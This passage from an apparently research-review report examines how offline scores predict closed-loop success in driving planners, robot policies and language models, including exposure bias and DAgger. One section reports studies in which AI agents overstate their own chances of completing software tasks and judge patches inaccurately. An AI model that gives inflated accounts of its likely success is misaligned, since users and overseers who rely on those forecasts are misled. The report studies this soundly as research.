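| Time before a possible collision (TTC) | 8 | 0.59 |
| Avoiding collisions (NC) | 8 | 0.45 |

The samples are too small for the contrast between −0.36 and 0.90 to be decisive. The correlation for distance has a p-value of 0.43, so if there were no true correlation, a value at least this far from zero would occur 43% of the time. This doesn't prove that the true correlation is zero. With seven planners, an approximate 95% confidence interval runs from −0.9 to 0.5, so distance could be a very good guide or a misleading one. For the PDM score, the interval runs from about 0.5 to 0.98.

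The correlation for distance is also not robust. Ranking the seven planners by the values printed in the paper gives −0.14 instead of −0.36. Without TCP, which has by far the largest distance error, the correlation becomes +0.37, which would mean that planners further from the human driver's path tended to drive better.

Only three planners appear in both samples, and the closed-loop scores for the two samples follow different rules. The PDM score ranks the three planners correctly, while distance ranks them in reverse order. This is the fairest comparison available in the data, but a random ranking of three planners would be correct one time in six.

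Published scores are also noisy. Repeated Bench2Drive runs of the same model can differ by about five points, and most planners have only one published result. Some of the eight planners in the PDM sample have scores that differ by less than that. Wang and colleagues matched model configurations where they could, but acknowledge that differences in training data or image-processing networks may remain.

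SafeDrive departs most from the overall pattern. It ranked third of eight on the PDM score and had the best results for avoiding collisions, but came fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues argue that it drives too cautiously, which barely affects its score over four seconds but leads to penalties for slow driving over a whole route. This doesn't fit well with their description of the scoring rules, which count slow driving in a separate efficiency score for these eight planners. Excessive caution could still hurt SafeDrive in other ways, such as leaving it stuck in traffic.

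Aich and colleagues found a weaker relationship for the PDM score. They tested 82 versions of one driving model on 36 CARLA routes with an average length of 1.5 kilometers. The PDM score had a correlation of 0.69 with the driving score, lower than that of their own measure. The two steering measures that had done best in the 2018 study did worse here, with correlations of 0.22 for confusion between left, straight and right and 0.56 for large errors relative to the expert's steering. Aich and colleagues attribute the drop to harder routes and to a closed-loop score that includes infractions.

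Their own measure gives more weight to errors in situations where the model is uncertain. They run the network several times on the same input, each time with a random part of it switched off, and calculate the variance $u_i$ of its predictions for frame $i$. With $\ell_k$ standing for ordinary error measures, such as absolute and squared error, the score is

$$\sum_k \beta_k\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}u_i^{\gamma}\,\ell_k(i)$$

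where γ sets how strongly uncertainty counts and the $\beta_k$ are weights for the different measures. The idea is that uncertain moments are often the rare or difficult ones that an ordinary average hides. The best earlier measure in their comparison had a correlation of 0.61, so the gain is modest. On a small remote-controlled car driving among pedestrians, plain absolute error had a higher correlation with the driving score than the uncertainty-weighted version did.

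Aich and colleagues obtained their 82 versions by changing the sensors, the image-processing network and the length of training, and by switching off 10% to 30% of some networks during the driving tests. Including these deliberately damaged policies widens the range of scores, which tends to raise correlations. They also optimized the weights $\beta_k$. If they used the same 82 versions to optimize the weights and to compute the correlation, 0.69 is probably somewhat too high.

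In many self-driving cars, one model predicts how other road users will move and a separate planner decides what the car should do. *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch et al., 2025) found that prediction models with higher offline accuracy did not always lead to better driving, and that in some cases models with up to 86% fewer parameters did as well or better. It also found that driving performance depended on whether the predictions stayed consistent from one moment to the next and suited the planner.

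### One model family at Waymo

Planners from different research groups differ in architecture, sensors and training data, so differences in their results can have many causes. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) avoided most of this problem in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* by varying the size and training of a single type of model. At Waymo, they trained 84 models, ranging from 0.9 million to 118 million parameters, on data from 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. The models predicted the movements of eight road users at a time. The researchers then fine-tuned models from this series to plan for Waymo's own car and ran them in 30-second simulations in which some of the other road users could react.

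Baniodeh and colleagues found that closed-loop failures fell as training compute rose, along a curve similar to the one for held-out loss. They conclude that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance, and suggest that earlier studies found otherwise because they compared models that differed in many ways at once.

The study's design made agreement between the loss and the closed-loop score more likely. A simulation counted as a failure if the car caused a collision, or if it made much more or much less progress than the human driver had, so the closed-loop score partly measures imitation, as the loss does. Before the comparison, the researchers also ran each model in closed loop and adjusted its driving so that all the models were about equally assertive, which a developer who has only recordings can't do.

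Two scores that both improve with computation will agree over a wide range of model sizes even if neither can distinguish between two similar models. The report by Baniodeh and colleagues gives no correlation coefficient, so it doesn't show how reliably loss would identify the better of two models trained with the same amount of computation. Wang and colleagues cite the report as evidence that the relationship doesn't hold between architectures, but Baniodeh and colleagues tested only one architecture.

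### Critical moments in robot manipulation

Researchers in robot manipulation have doubted for years that held-out error reliably predicts success. *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites six earlier works for the view that squared action error often correlates weakly with success. One of them is the 2021 paper by Mandlekar and colleagues that introduced robomimic, a widely used set of manipulation tasks and human demonstrations.

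Huang and colleagues explain the problem with a robot that picks up a bottle and moves it. The gripper has to line up accurately with the bottle, but it can then carry the bottle along a high or a low path. Carrying takes up much of the recording and its actions vary a lot, so it accounts for most of the error even though it seldom decides whether the task succeeds.

Critical Interval MSE (CI-MSE, where MSE is mean squared error) first selects the parts of each held-out recording that matter most. A vision-language model marks short intervals in the video, following the same instructions for every task. An interval may run from when the gripper is about 5 centimeters from an object until the gripper touches it, or from about 10 centimeters away from a target until the object is in place. The model also marks risky handling, such as moving a fragile object. If the demonstrator tried the same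 step several times, the model marks only the last attempt. CI-MSE excludes all other frames.

The next step makes the policy's predictions resemble what the robot would actually do. At each moment, the policy predicts a series of future actions, so several predictions exist for the same moment. In rollouts, the robot can average them to move more smoothly, which is called temporal ensembling. CI-MSE uses the same average:

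$$\bar a_t=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\hat a_{t\mid t-h}$$

Here $\hat a_{t\mid t-h}$ is the action for step $t$ that the policy predicted $h$ steps earlier, and H is 8 in the main experiments. The observations still come from the expert's recording, so averaging does not show where the robot would have ended up.

CI-MSE then allows for small differences in timing by a method called dynamic time warping. It pairs the steps of the predicted sequence with the steps of the expert's, keeping both in order, and looks for the pairing P with the smallest average error:

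$$\min_P\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(p,q)\in P}\lVert \bar a_p-a_q\rVert^2,\qquad |p-q|\le w$$

The window $w$ limits how far apart two paired steps may be. Suppose 0 means an open gripper and 1 a closed one, and the expert's sequence is 0, 0, 1, 1 while the policy's is 0, 0, 0, 1. A step-by-step comparison counts an error at the third step. With a window of one step, the two sequences match exactly, because the policy closes the gripper one step after the expert does.

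The final score is the median error over the selected frames. Huang and colleagues compare it with a raw squared error, which is also a median, but over all frames in the recording and without the averaging or time warping.

One study tested 27 vision-language-action policies in simulation, with 240 rollouts each on 12 tasks. The rank correlation with success rate was −0.61 for raw error and −0.87 for CI-MSE. Choosing the policy with the lowest raw error would have given a success rate of 10.8%, while choosing the one with the lowest CI-MSE would have given 53.3%, the highest of the 27.

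The policies fall into six families, each varying one part of the design. (One policy belongs to two families.)

| What varies | Policies | ρ for raw error | ρ for CI-MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 3 | −0.50 | −1.00 |
| Amount of training data | 5 | +0.90 | −0.70 |
| Training steps | 5 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Fine-tuning method | 6 | −0.77 | −0.94 |
| Size of the part that outputs actions | 5 | −0.70 | −0.70 |
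| Underlying vision-language model | 4 | −0.40 | −1.00 |

Raw error ranked the policies perfectly by training steps, where all of them were stages of one training run, which resembles the agreement at Waymo. When the policies differed in the amount of training data, it ranked them almost exactly backwards (+0.90), but that result depends on very small differences. Four of the five policies had between 42 and 48 successes in 240 rollouts, so their order could easily change in a repeat. The policy trained on the least data was clearly worse, with only 26 successes, yet it had the lowest raw error. It is therefore safe to conclude only that raw error badly misjudged one policy in this family.

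Huang and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of −0.90 to −0.80 for the overall correlation of CI-MSE. They calculated it by resampling rollouts, so it accounts for variation between rollouts but not for the choice of policies. Treating the 27 policies as a random sample gives a rough interval of −0.95 to −0.70. Even that is too narrow if the policies are alike, and most of them are variants of a single model, X-VLA.

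Selecting critical intervals contributed most of the improvement. Adding this step alone to raw error strengthened the correlation from −0.61 to −0.78, while averaging alone gave −0.67 and time warping alone −0.68. The intervals did not need to be exact, since moving them by up to 40% of their length made little difference. Dividing errors by the size of the movement, another way to stop large carrying motions from dominating, helped only slightly.

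The results were less consistent in unfamiliar situations. With objects in new positions, CI-MSE had a correlation of −0.88 and raw error −0.77. With new backgrounds and table textures, the two were about equal, at −0.66 and −0.68. On five tasks absent from training, CI-MSE had a correlation of −0.69 and raw error −0.36, but choosing by either measure still gave a success rate 12 percentage points below the best.

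The tests on a physical robot arm covered four tasks, each run once with new objects and once in new surroundings. CI-MSE picked the best policy in four of these eight settings, and raw error did so in two. Each setting had only four policies, so a perfect ranking would occur by chance once in 24 attempts. For towel folding and unplugging a charger, different people recorded the training and validation data. Correlations were weaker for these tasks, and for unplugging in new surroundings both measures had a ρ of +0.40. A policy may get a high error only because it learned one operator's style and the validation data reflect another's.

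CI-MSE penalizes valid solutions that the demonstrators did not use, and Huang and colleagues consider it less suitable for long tasks that need planning or memory. They recommend using it to compare similar policies during development, not to replace rollouts.

### From rankings to success rates

Trying many offline scores and keeping the best one introduces the same selection bias as keeping the best of ten checkpoints. In *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026) screened 108 offline measures to see whether any predicted when control would collapse in a simulated spacecraft landing. Their controller chose actions using a learned model of what would happen next, rather than by behavior cloning. Collapse varied between training runs with identical data and settings, much as reward varied between neighboring checkpoints of the cloned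 walking robot. None of the measures passed a permutation test, which compares an observed association with those in randomly shuffled data. The best candidate then failed to predict collapse in new training runs.

CI-MSE has not been tested this way on new policies in simulation. Huang and colleagues used the averaging length and time window that gave the strongest correlation on the same 27 policies. The effect is probably small, because CI-MSE also did better than raw error at nearby settings.

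Even if a correlation held up on new policies, it would measure only how well an offline score ranks them, not whether its estimates are too high. For example, if five policies succeed in 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% of rollouts, and an offline method estimates each rate 30 points too high, the correlation is still perfect.

Most of the offline scores in these studies can't be converted directly into a success rate. A developer could predict a new policy's success rate by fitting a curve to the results of earlier policies, but policies with almost the same score can perform very differently. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, six policies with a CI-MSE between 0.00289 and 0.00291 had success rates from 17.5% to 28.7%. Part of that spread is chance, since each rate comes from 240 rollouts. The differences are larger for raw error. Five policies with a raw error between 0.0064 and 0.0067 had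 success rates from 22.5% to 53.3%.

The PDM score is easier to misread as a success rate because its maximum is 100. SafeDrive scored 91.6 but completed 42.4% of the Bench2Drive routes without an infraction, and SparseDriveV2 scored 92.0 but completed 70.0%. These differences don't measure optimism in the strict sense, since the two benchmarks use different roads, traffic and definitions of success.

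An offline score can also be far too pessimistic. In Codevilla and colleagues' study, the measure that identified the best driver in 10 of 12 comparisons counts a frame as wrong if the steering differs from the expert's by 10% or more. On a straight road the expert's steering angle is close to zero, so almost any deviation counts as wrong. One network was wrong by this measure on 89% of frames in the training town, but completed 24 of its 25 trips there.

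## Language models as imitators and as judges of their own success

Language models also learn by imitation, from text people have written. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. At each point in a human passage, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and training raises the probability of the token the writer chose. The next prediction again starts from the writer's text, even if the model would have continued differently. In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) show that this is behavior cloning with logarithmic loss, the loss that Foster, Block and Misra analyzed and tried on text generation. When the trained model writes, every token it picks becomes part of the context for the next one, so a generated text is a rollout.

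### Exposure bias

Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, because during training the model sees only contexts written by people. In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015), Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues warned that errors can build up quickly along a generated sequence. Their method starts training with the true previous token and gradually substitutes tokens the model generated. It improved results on several tasks and contributed to a winning entry in an image captioning contest. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) proposed training on whole sequences of the model's own predictions.

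Both remedies assume that the bias is serious, and researchers who measured it disagree about that. Arora and colleagues used GPT-2, an early language model, in a version with 117 million parameters. It received the first 50 tokens of 20,000 Wikipedia passages and continued each one up to a length of 512. Measuring errors in contexts that no person wrote requires an expert who can respond to any context, so the researchers used a copy of GPT-2 with extra training on Wikipedia as a stand-in. Let $R_l$ be the model's total error over $l$ tokens of its own text, and $\varepsilon_l$ its average error per token on human text. The excess due to feedback is then

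$$\frac{R_l-l\varepsilon_l}{l\varepsilon_l}$$

The excess was 39% when the model sampled each token from its predicted probabilities, and 61% when it always took the most probable token (greedy decoding). It grew roughly in proportion to length, so part of the total error grew with the square of the length, as the theory allows. Over 500 tokens, the worst-case bound of $T^2\varepsilon$ is 500 times the error estimated from held-out text, but the measured totals were only 1.25 to 1.7 times that estimate, depending on the decoding method.

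Developers usually report a language model's held-out error as perplexity, the exponential of the average logarithmic loss. Perplexity doesn't depend on how the model picks its tokens, although the text it generates does. With greedy decoding, 90% of the four-token sequences were repeats, compared with 19% for random sampling and 3% in human writing. Feedback may not fully explain the repetition, since some of it could arise because greedy decoding turns the model into a different policy from the one perplexity measures.

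*Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019; later retitled *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*) found much less damage. If errors accumulate, a model should continue human text much better than its own. The researchers gave a model 20 to 60 words of either kind after a human-written opening and scored the next 20 words. Automatic scores were at most about 1% better after human text. Crowd workers rated the continuations of human text about 1% higher for quality and 3% to 4% higher for consistency with the preceding text. Neither difference clearly increased with the length of the preceding text.

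He and colleagues also solved the problem of the missing expert by having a large model write all the training data for a smaller one. The large model was then the true expert, and could supply the correct probabilities in any context. Arora and colleagues' stand-in had learned only from human text, so its probabilities are least reliable in strange contexts, such as a sentence repeated ten times. The small model's probabilities were at most 3% further from the large model's on its own text than on the large model's text. When He and colleagues shuffled the words of the preceding text, the small model's probabilities were 88% further off, but the effect faded as it continued writing.

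He and colleagues give a reason to expect exposure bias to have a small effect. Suppose half of all human texts begin with A and half with B, and a model continues badly after A and perfectly after B. Exposure bias would be large if the model began 90% of its own texts with A. But they argue that bad continuations after A suggest the training data contained few texts beginning with A, in which case the model would seldom write A. This argument applies to a model that samples from its probabilities, but greedy decoding can make a rare context common.

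The measurements disagree less than the conclusions do. If the 39% excess for random sampling grew steadily over 500 tokens, it would be only about 5% after 60 tokens, near the end of the range that He and colleagues tested. Errors also matter less in open-ended prose, because a competent writer can continue sensibly from almost any sentence.

### Tasks with a right answer at every step

Mistakes matter more when later steps depend on earlier ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested models on a task that needs no planning, in which they looked up numbers in a dictionary at each turn and added them to a running sum. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on. Errors in the history made further errors more likely, and larger models were no less prone to this. Asking a model to check its own work didn't fully solve the problem. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context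 helped considerably, but only because this task doesn't require a long memory.

The cause may be imitation itself. In human writing, a page with many arithmetic mistakes probably continues with more, so a model that has learned this pattern would treat its own mistakes as evidence about the writer. The cloned policy in the lever game made the same error when it treated its own guesses as an expert's choices. The running-sum experiment doesn't prove that this is the cause.

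According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), which summarizes the same work, the effect of past errors disappeared when the models reasoned at length before each answer. In that paper's own experiments, models could keep a simple count, adding one at each step, over lengths at which they failed to keep a running sum. Failure on long tasks therefore depends not only on length but also on how difficult each step is and whether the model can work out its answer from scratch.

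Evidence from longer reasoning is harder to interpret. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) compared a small model's next-token probabilities after its own reasoning with those after a stronger model's reasoning on the same problem. The difference generally increased as the reasoning got longer. But two correct solutions to a math problem can diverge, so a growing difference doesn't necessarily mean a growing error rate.

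### Copying a stronger model

In 2023, several groups trained open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that these models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace et al., 2023) tested this claim with models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. In blind comparisons on 255 prompts, crowd workers judged about 70% of an imitation model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

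However, the imitation training did not improve the model's scores on general knowledge and coding tests, which have known answers. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31. The model had learned ChatGPT's style. By GPT-4's judgment, the share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Raters without expert knowledge or much time could easily miss factual errors in such answers, and GPT-4's quality ratings followed the same trends as the human raters'.

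This overoptimism doesn't depend on feedback. The raters scored the model's own output, as in a rollout, but they rewarded the qualities that were easiest to copy. Imitation worked better for a narrow skill. Training on about 6,000 questions and answers ChatGPT had written in the style of Natural Questions raised the score to 27.

Later methods have produced gains that automatic tests confirm. Distillation trains a student model to reproduce a teacher model's outputs. Ordinarily, the student learns from text that the teacher wrote, which creates exposure bias. In on-policy distillation, as *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) explains, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies the targets for each next token. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* contrasts this with reinforcement learning, where a student may learn that its final answer was wrong but not which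 step was wrong.

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) applied a similar idea to software agents, systems in which a language model reads files, runs commands and edits code over many turns. The student acts in some turns and the teacher in others, and the student learns from the teacher's answers in the situations that arise. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues that agents must fix, success rates were higher than with the strongest alternative training method, by 3.9 percentage points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 3.6 points for an 8-billion-parameter model.

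These gains qualify the 2023 conclusion without reversing it. Repairing software is a specific skill, and Gudibande and colleagues had already found that imitation can teach specific skills. The software experiments don't test whether a small model can acquire a stronger model's general knowledge.

Training on the student's own outputs also has limits, because the teacher may give poor guidance in situations it would not have caused. *Backtracking When It Strays* found that when the student reasoned poorly, the teacher mostly lowered the probability of the student's tokens and gave little positive guidance. In *Stochastic Teacher Intervention for Agentic On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the teacher takes over some turns, with a probability that depends on how much the two models disagree. This method outperformed standard on-policy distillation, with the largest gains on the longest tasks.

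In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) distilled five models that reason at length before answering. Each model's teacher was a copy of itself with access to extra information, such as the solution to a math problem. Distillation lowered accuracy on competition problems by as much as 17% of its original value.

### When a model forecasts its own success

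So far, this report has discussed developers who overestimate a model's performance. A language model can also overestimate its own chance of success when a user asks how likely it is to complete a task. This error is separate from a misleading training loss. A developer may know from proper tests that an agent succeeds 22% of the time, even though the agent's average forecast is 77%. A model with a misleading loss may not make any forecasts. The developer is misled by an agent's forecasts only if they rely on them instead of testing the agent.

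A low loss is also not evidence that the model's forecasts of its own success are accurate. Logarithmic loss rewards accurate probabilities for the next token in human text, and human text contains no record of how the model's future attempts will turn out.

Forecasts are calibrated if, among all the tasks with a forecast of 70%, the model completes 70%, and likewise for every other value. Researchers summarize the error as

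$$\text{overconfidence}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat p_i-y_i)$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the forecast for task $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. This is optimism again, with the model's forecast as the estimate. A value of zero doesn't prove calibration, since errors in opposite directions can cancel.

Calibration also differs from the ability to tell easy tasks from impossible ones. An agent that succeeds on 30% of tasks and forecasts a 30% chance of success on every task is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't help a user decide which tasks to give it. Researchers measure this ability with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

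Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected forecasts on 100 difficult software tasks from SWE-bench Pro in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. For each of three models, one agent attempted the tasks and another agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. The estimating agent saw either the task before work began, the work in progress, or the finished code change (the patch), and it could not run tests. The table gives the average forecast minus the actual success rate, in percentage points.

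| Time of the forecast | GPT-5.2-Codex (35% success) | Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | +35 | +77 | +37 |
| A quarter of the way through | +32 | +65 | +31 |
| Halfway | +28 | +58 | +10 |
| Three quarters of the way | +12 | +45 | −10 |
| After the work, ordinary review | +39 | +55 | +34 |
| After the work, told to look for bugs | +26 | +40 | +20 |

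Claude Opus 4.5 late in the run was the only case of underconfidence, but this did not reflect better judgment. Its forecasts fell by an average of 46 points for attempts that succeeded and 38 points for attempts that failed. The average forecast went from above the actual success rate to below it, while the AUROC at that stage was 0.52, hardly better than guessing at which attempts would succeed.

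Seeing the finished patch didn't help much either. All three models had a slightly lower AUROC after the work than before it, though with 100 tasks these differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch distracts the models from how hard the task is.

The size of the overconfidence is partly due to the choice of hard tasks. If an agent's forecasts average about 70% whatever the task, they will be far too high on tasks where it succeeds 25% of the time and too low where it succeeds 90%. *Blind Spots* (2026) found a mild version of this effect on two sets of tasks in a computer terminal. All the models gave lower forecasts on the harder set, but their success rates dropped by more. From the easier set to the harder one, the gap between forecast and success rate grew from 13 to 15 points for GLM-5.2, and for two small models, from 22 to 24 points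 (Tmax-9B) and from 38 to 41 points (Qwen3.5-9B).

Language models have predicted their own success better on short questions than on software tasks. Kadavath and colleagues reported in 2022 that models can predict which questions they will answer correctly. Cash and colleagues found in 2025 that models' predictions of their own performance on trivia and on interpreting drawings were typically at least as accurate as people's. A forecast for a software task has to cover a long series of actions whose results the model has not yet seen.

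### Newer models, experience and separate judges

Language models' forecasts of their own success haven't reliably improved as the models' other abilities have. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from three families to forecast their success on 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model was overconfident. Overconfidence declined steadily with general ability among the Claude models, but not among the Llama or GPT models. On the longer tasks of SWE-bench Verified, models that reason at length forecast their success no better than other models did, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

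To test whether models become more cautious after failing, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. A correct program earned a dollar and a wrong one cost a dollar. Each model could solve half of the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while accepting only the solvable ones would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. Each model could see the results of its earlier contracts and was instructed to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

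At the end, every model still forecast success on more than half of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline contracts, accepting about half by the fifth, and its profits rose. But its forecasts fell only a little, and it didn't get better at recognizing the solvable tasks. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and made almost no profit. In general, the models' decisions were roughly rational given their forecasts, so the losses came mainly from forecasts that were too high.

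A second opinion reduces overoptimism but does not eliminate it. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, instructing the reviewer to look for bugs lowered the forecasts for all three models. For one short patch that failed, an ordinary reviewer had estimated an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer found that another part of the program would still leave out the new field, and estimated 25%.

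For GPT-5.2-Codex, looking for bugs lowered the forecasts by nearly the same amount for good and bad patches (11 and 12 points). A simple statistical correction, fitted to past forecasts and outcomes, reduced the average calibration error to 1 point, compared with 30 points for the bug-finding review. But such a correction can't improve how well the forecasts separate good patches from bad ones. For Gemini and Claude, the bug-finding review lowered forecasts more for bad patches, as a useful judge should, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

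A judge built on a different model may make the same errors. Before starting work, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. When Kaddour and colleagues had models judge each other's patches on 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. Favoring one's own work therefore can't explain the overconfidence in general, and using a different company's model as the judge didn't remove it.

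## Collecting expert labels on the learner's own states

Expert recordings can't show how often a policy errs in states that the expert never visits. The most direct way to get this information is to run the policy, see which states it reaches, and ask the expert what to do there. The expert's answers can be used to train a better policy and to measure $\varepsilon_\pi$, the policy's disagreement with the expert in the states the policy reaches.

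### The DAgger loop

Ross and Bagnell's early version of this idea trains a separate policy for each step of the task. The first policy learns what the expert does at the first decision. An engineer then lets that policy make the first decision, hands control to the expert, and trains a second policy on what the expert does next. As Bagnell explains, each policy is then used on the same distribution of states it was trained on. But a drive of 1,000 steps requires training 1,000 policies one after another.

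DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011, needs only one policy at a time. The first round is ordinary behavior cloning. In each later round, the current policy acts, and the expert labels each state the policy reaches with the right action. The learner adds these examples to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the full set. In the simplest version, the expert's labels don't affect the run, so the policy's mistakes have their usual consequences.

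In the lane example, the first round of data contains only views from the center. The cloned policy drifts to the edge, where the expert labels the views with steering back, and the next policy can learn from those labels. Keeping the old data preserves the new policy's ability to drive in the center.

Early policies may spend much of their time in states that a better policy would never reach. DAgger can therefore let the expert control a random fraction β of the steps, with β shrinking each round.

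### What the guarantee promises

Let $\pi_i$ be the policy that acts in round $i$, and let $\ell_i(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi_i}}[\ell(s,\pi)]$ be the error of any policy $\pi$ on the states that $\pi_i$ reaches. A learner is *no-regret* if, over N rounds,

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ell_i(\pi_i)\;-\;\min_{\pi}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ell_i(\pi)\;\le\;\gamma_N,\qquad \gamma_N\to 0$$

The average on the left is over each policy's error on states it has not yet trained on. The minimum, $\varepsilon_N$, is the error of the best single policy for all the rounds together, chosen in hindsight.

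Since $\ell_i(\pi_i)$ is the error of $\pi_i$ on its own states, the definition says that these errors average at most $\varepsilon_N+\gamma_N$. The lowest of N numbers can't exceed their average, so at least one policy in the sequence has

$$\varepsilon_\pi\le\varepsilon_N+\gamma_N$$

The recoverability theorem implies that that policy's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most $uT(\varepsilon_N+\gamma_N)$. If the number of rounds is on the order of $uT$, ignoring logarithmic factors, the $uT\gamma_N$ term shrinks to a constant, and the bound becomes $uT\varepsilon_N$ plus that constant.

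Bagnell interprets this to mean that either some policy in the sequence does well on the states it visits, or no available policy can fit the pooled data. In the second case, the developer can see that the training error is high. But in behavior cloning, the training error can be low even when the policy does badly on the states it visits.

The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, roughly one shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Regularized linear models with squared error meet this condition, but neural networks generally don't. Bagnell argues the method works well in practice even when the condition fails. The good policy may not be the last one, although he says choosing the last is often sufficient.

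With limited data, the bound gets an extra term. If each round contains $m$ runs and the loss lies between 0 and 1, the term at 95% confidence is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln 20}{mN}}$$

With 20 rounds of one run each, the bound's sampling-error term is 0.55, too large for the bound to be useful as a performance estimate. Reducing the term to 0.001, or one error in a run of 1,000 steps, would take about six million runs. Ross and colleagues expect that a finer analysis would require a number of runs nearly proportional to T, which might mean tens of thousands for this task. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect the method to work, but a developer still has to measure the resulting policy's performance.

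### Scoring the final policy

The pooled data make a poor test set for the final policy, even though they include states that learners reached. The final policy was trained on them, so its error there tends to be too low, as training error usually is. The pool also mixes states from many earlier policies. After 20 rounds of equal size, each round supplies 5% of it. If the final policy mostly meets the kind of states that appeared in the last round, an error of 1% on the pool is compatible with an error of 20% in use. The pooled error can also be too high, because the pool includes difficult situations that only the early policies got into.

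Each round allows a better estimate with almost no extra work. When $\pi_i$ has just acted and the expert has labeled its states, no policy has yet trained on those labels, so scoring $\pi_i$ on them before retraining gives an unbiased estimate of its error on its own states. The proof for limited data also uses this fact. The policy has to make every decision in these runs, because if the expert takes each step with even 1% probability, nearly every run of 1,000 steps will contain some of the expert's actions.

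The policy from the last retraining has never been run, so the developer needs new runs to score it, with labels that stay out of training. The developer also needs new runs after picking the policy with the best score in the sequence, for the same reason as with the ten checkpoints. During these runs, the developer can count crashes or completed tasks directly instead of inferring them from disagreements with the expert.

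### The same number of examples from different states

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game. Bagnell's example of a cloned policy that soon drives off the road comes from the same game. The track floats in space, and whenever the kart fell off, the game returned it to the center. Each round added one lap of data, about 1,000 labeled images.

According to Bagnell, ordinary cloning averaged three to four falls per lap. More laps didn't help, because they were too similar to teach the model how to recover. With the same number of expert examples, DAgger's policies hardly ever fell after five rounds and never fell after 15. Both methods used the same kind of linear model, so the improvement came from the choice of states to label. Training and testing used the same single track.

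A second experiment used the game Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert. The cloned player often got stuck against an obstacle, because the expert always jumped well before reaching one. Players trained with DAgger learned to free themselves. They covered a distance of about 3,000 on average, on stages that averaged 4,200 to 4,300 in length, so some runs still ended early. A linear model probably could not copy the planner exactly, because the planner had access to the game's internal state and could simulate the future.

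DAgger improved accuracy only slightly in a handwriting task where the model's guesses had little effect on its later inputs. The model read each word letter by letter and used its previous guess as one of its inputs, but most of the input was the image of the current letter, which earlier guesses couldn't change. Ordinary training gave 83.6% correct letters, and DAgger gave 85.5%.

*DreamVLA* (2026) repeats the kart comparison with a vision-language-action model that controls a simulated humanoid robot. The table shows the percentage of successes in 100 runs of each task.

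| Training data | Trajectories | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert only | 200 | 0 | 51 | 59 | 0 |
| One DAgger round | 400 | 17 | 55 | 58 | 1 |
| Two DAgger rounds | 600 | 30 | 54 | 62 | 7 |
| Three DAgger rounds | 800 | 54 | 60 | 69 | 18 |
| Expert only | 800 | 0 | 54 | 57 | 0 |

Four times as much expert data made no clear difference on any task. The same number of trajectories collected with DAgger raised success from 0% to 54% on the first task and from 0% to 18% on the fourth. The gains on the other two tasks, 6 and 12 points over the same amount of expert data, could be due to chance. The cloned model already succeeded on those tasks more than half the time, so it may have had fewer unfamiliar states to learn about.

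### A drone in a forest

Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, used DAgger on a small physical drone. The drone flew forward at a fixed speed while a linear policy steered it left or right around trees using images from a single camera. After the first round, it sometimes flew into large trees in plain view. By the third, it rarely did. Unlike the kart comparison, this improvement doesn't isolate the benefit of labeling the learner's own states, because each round also added data.

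In sparse woodland, the drone's final policy flew about 50 meters per failure. The human pilot flew more than 220 meters without hitting a tree. At the drone's failure rate, the chance of flying that far without a failure would be only about 1%. In dense forest, the drone averaged about 40 meters per failure and the pilot about 80. But the final test there covered only 400 meters, or about ten failures, so the drone's true average could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to 80 meters. Bagnell's later remark that the drone was nearly as effective as a human pilot could therefore be true of the dense forest, but it doesn't fit the results from the sparse woodland.

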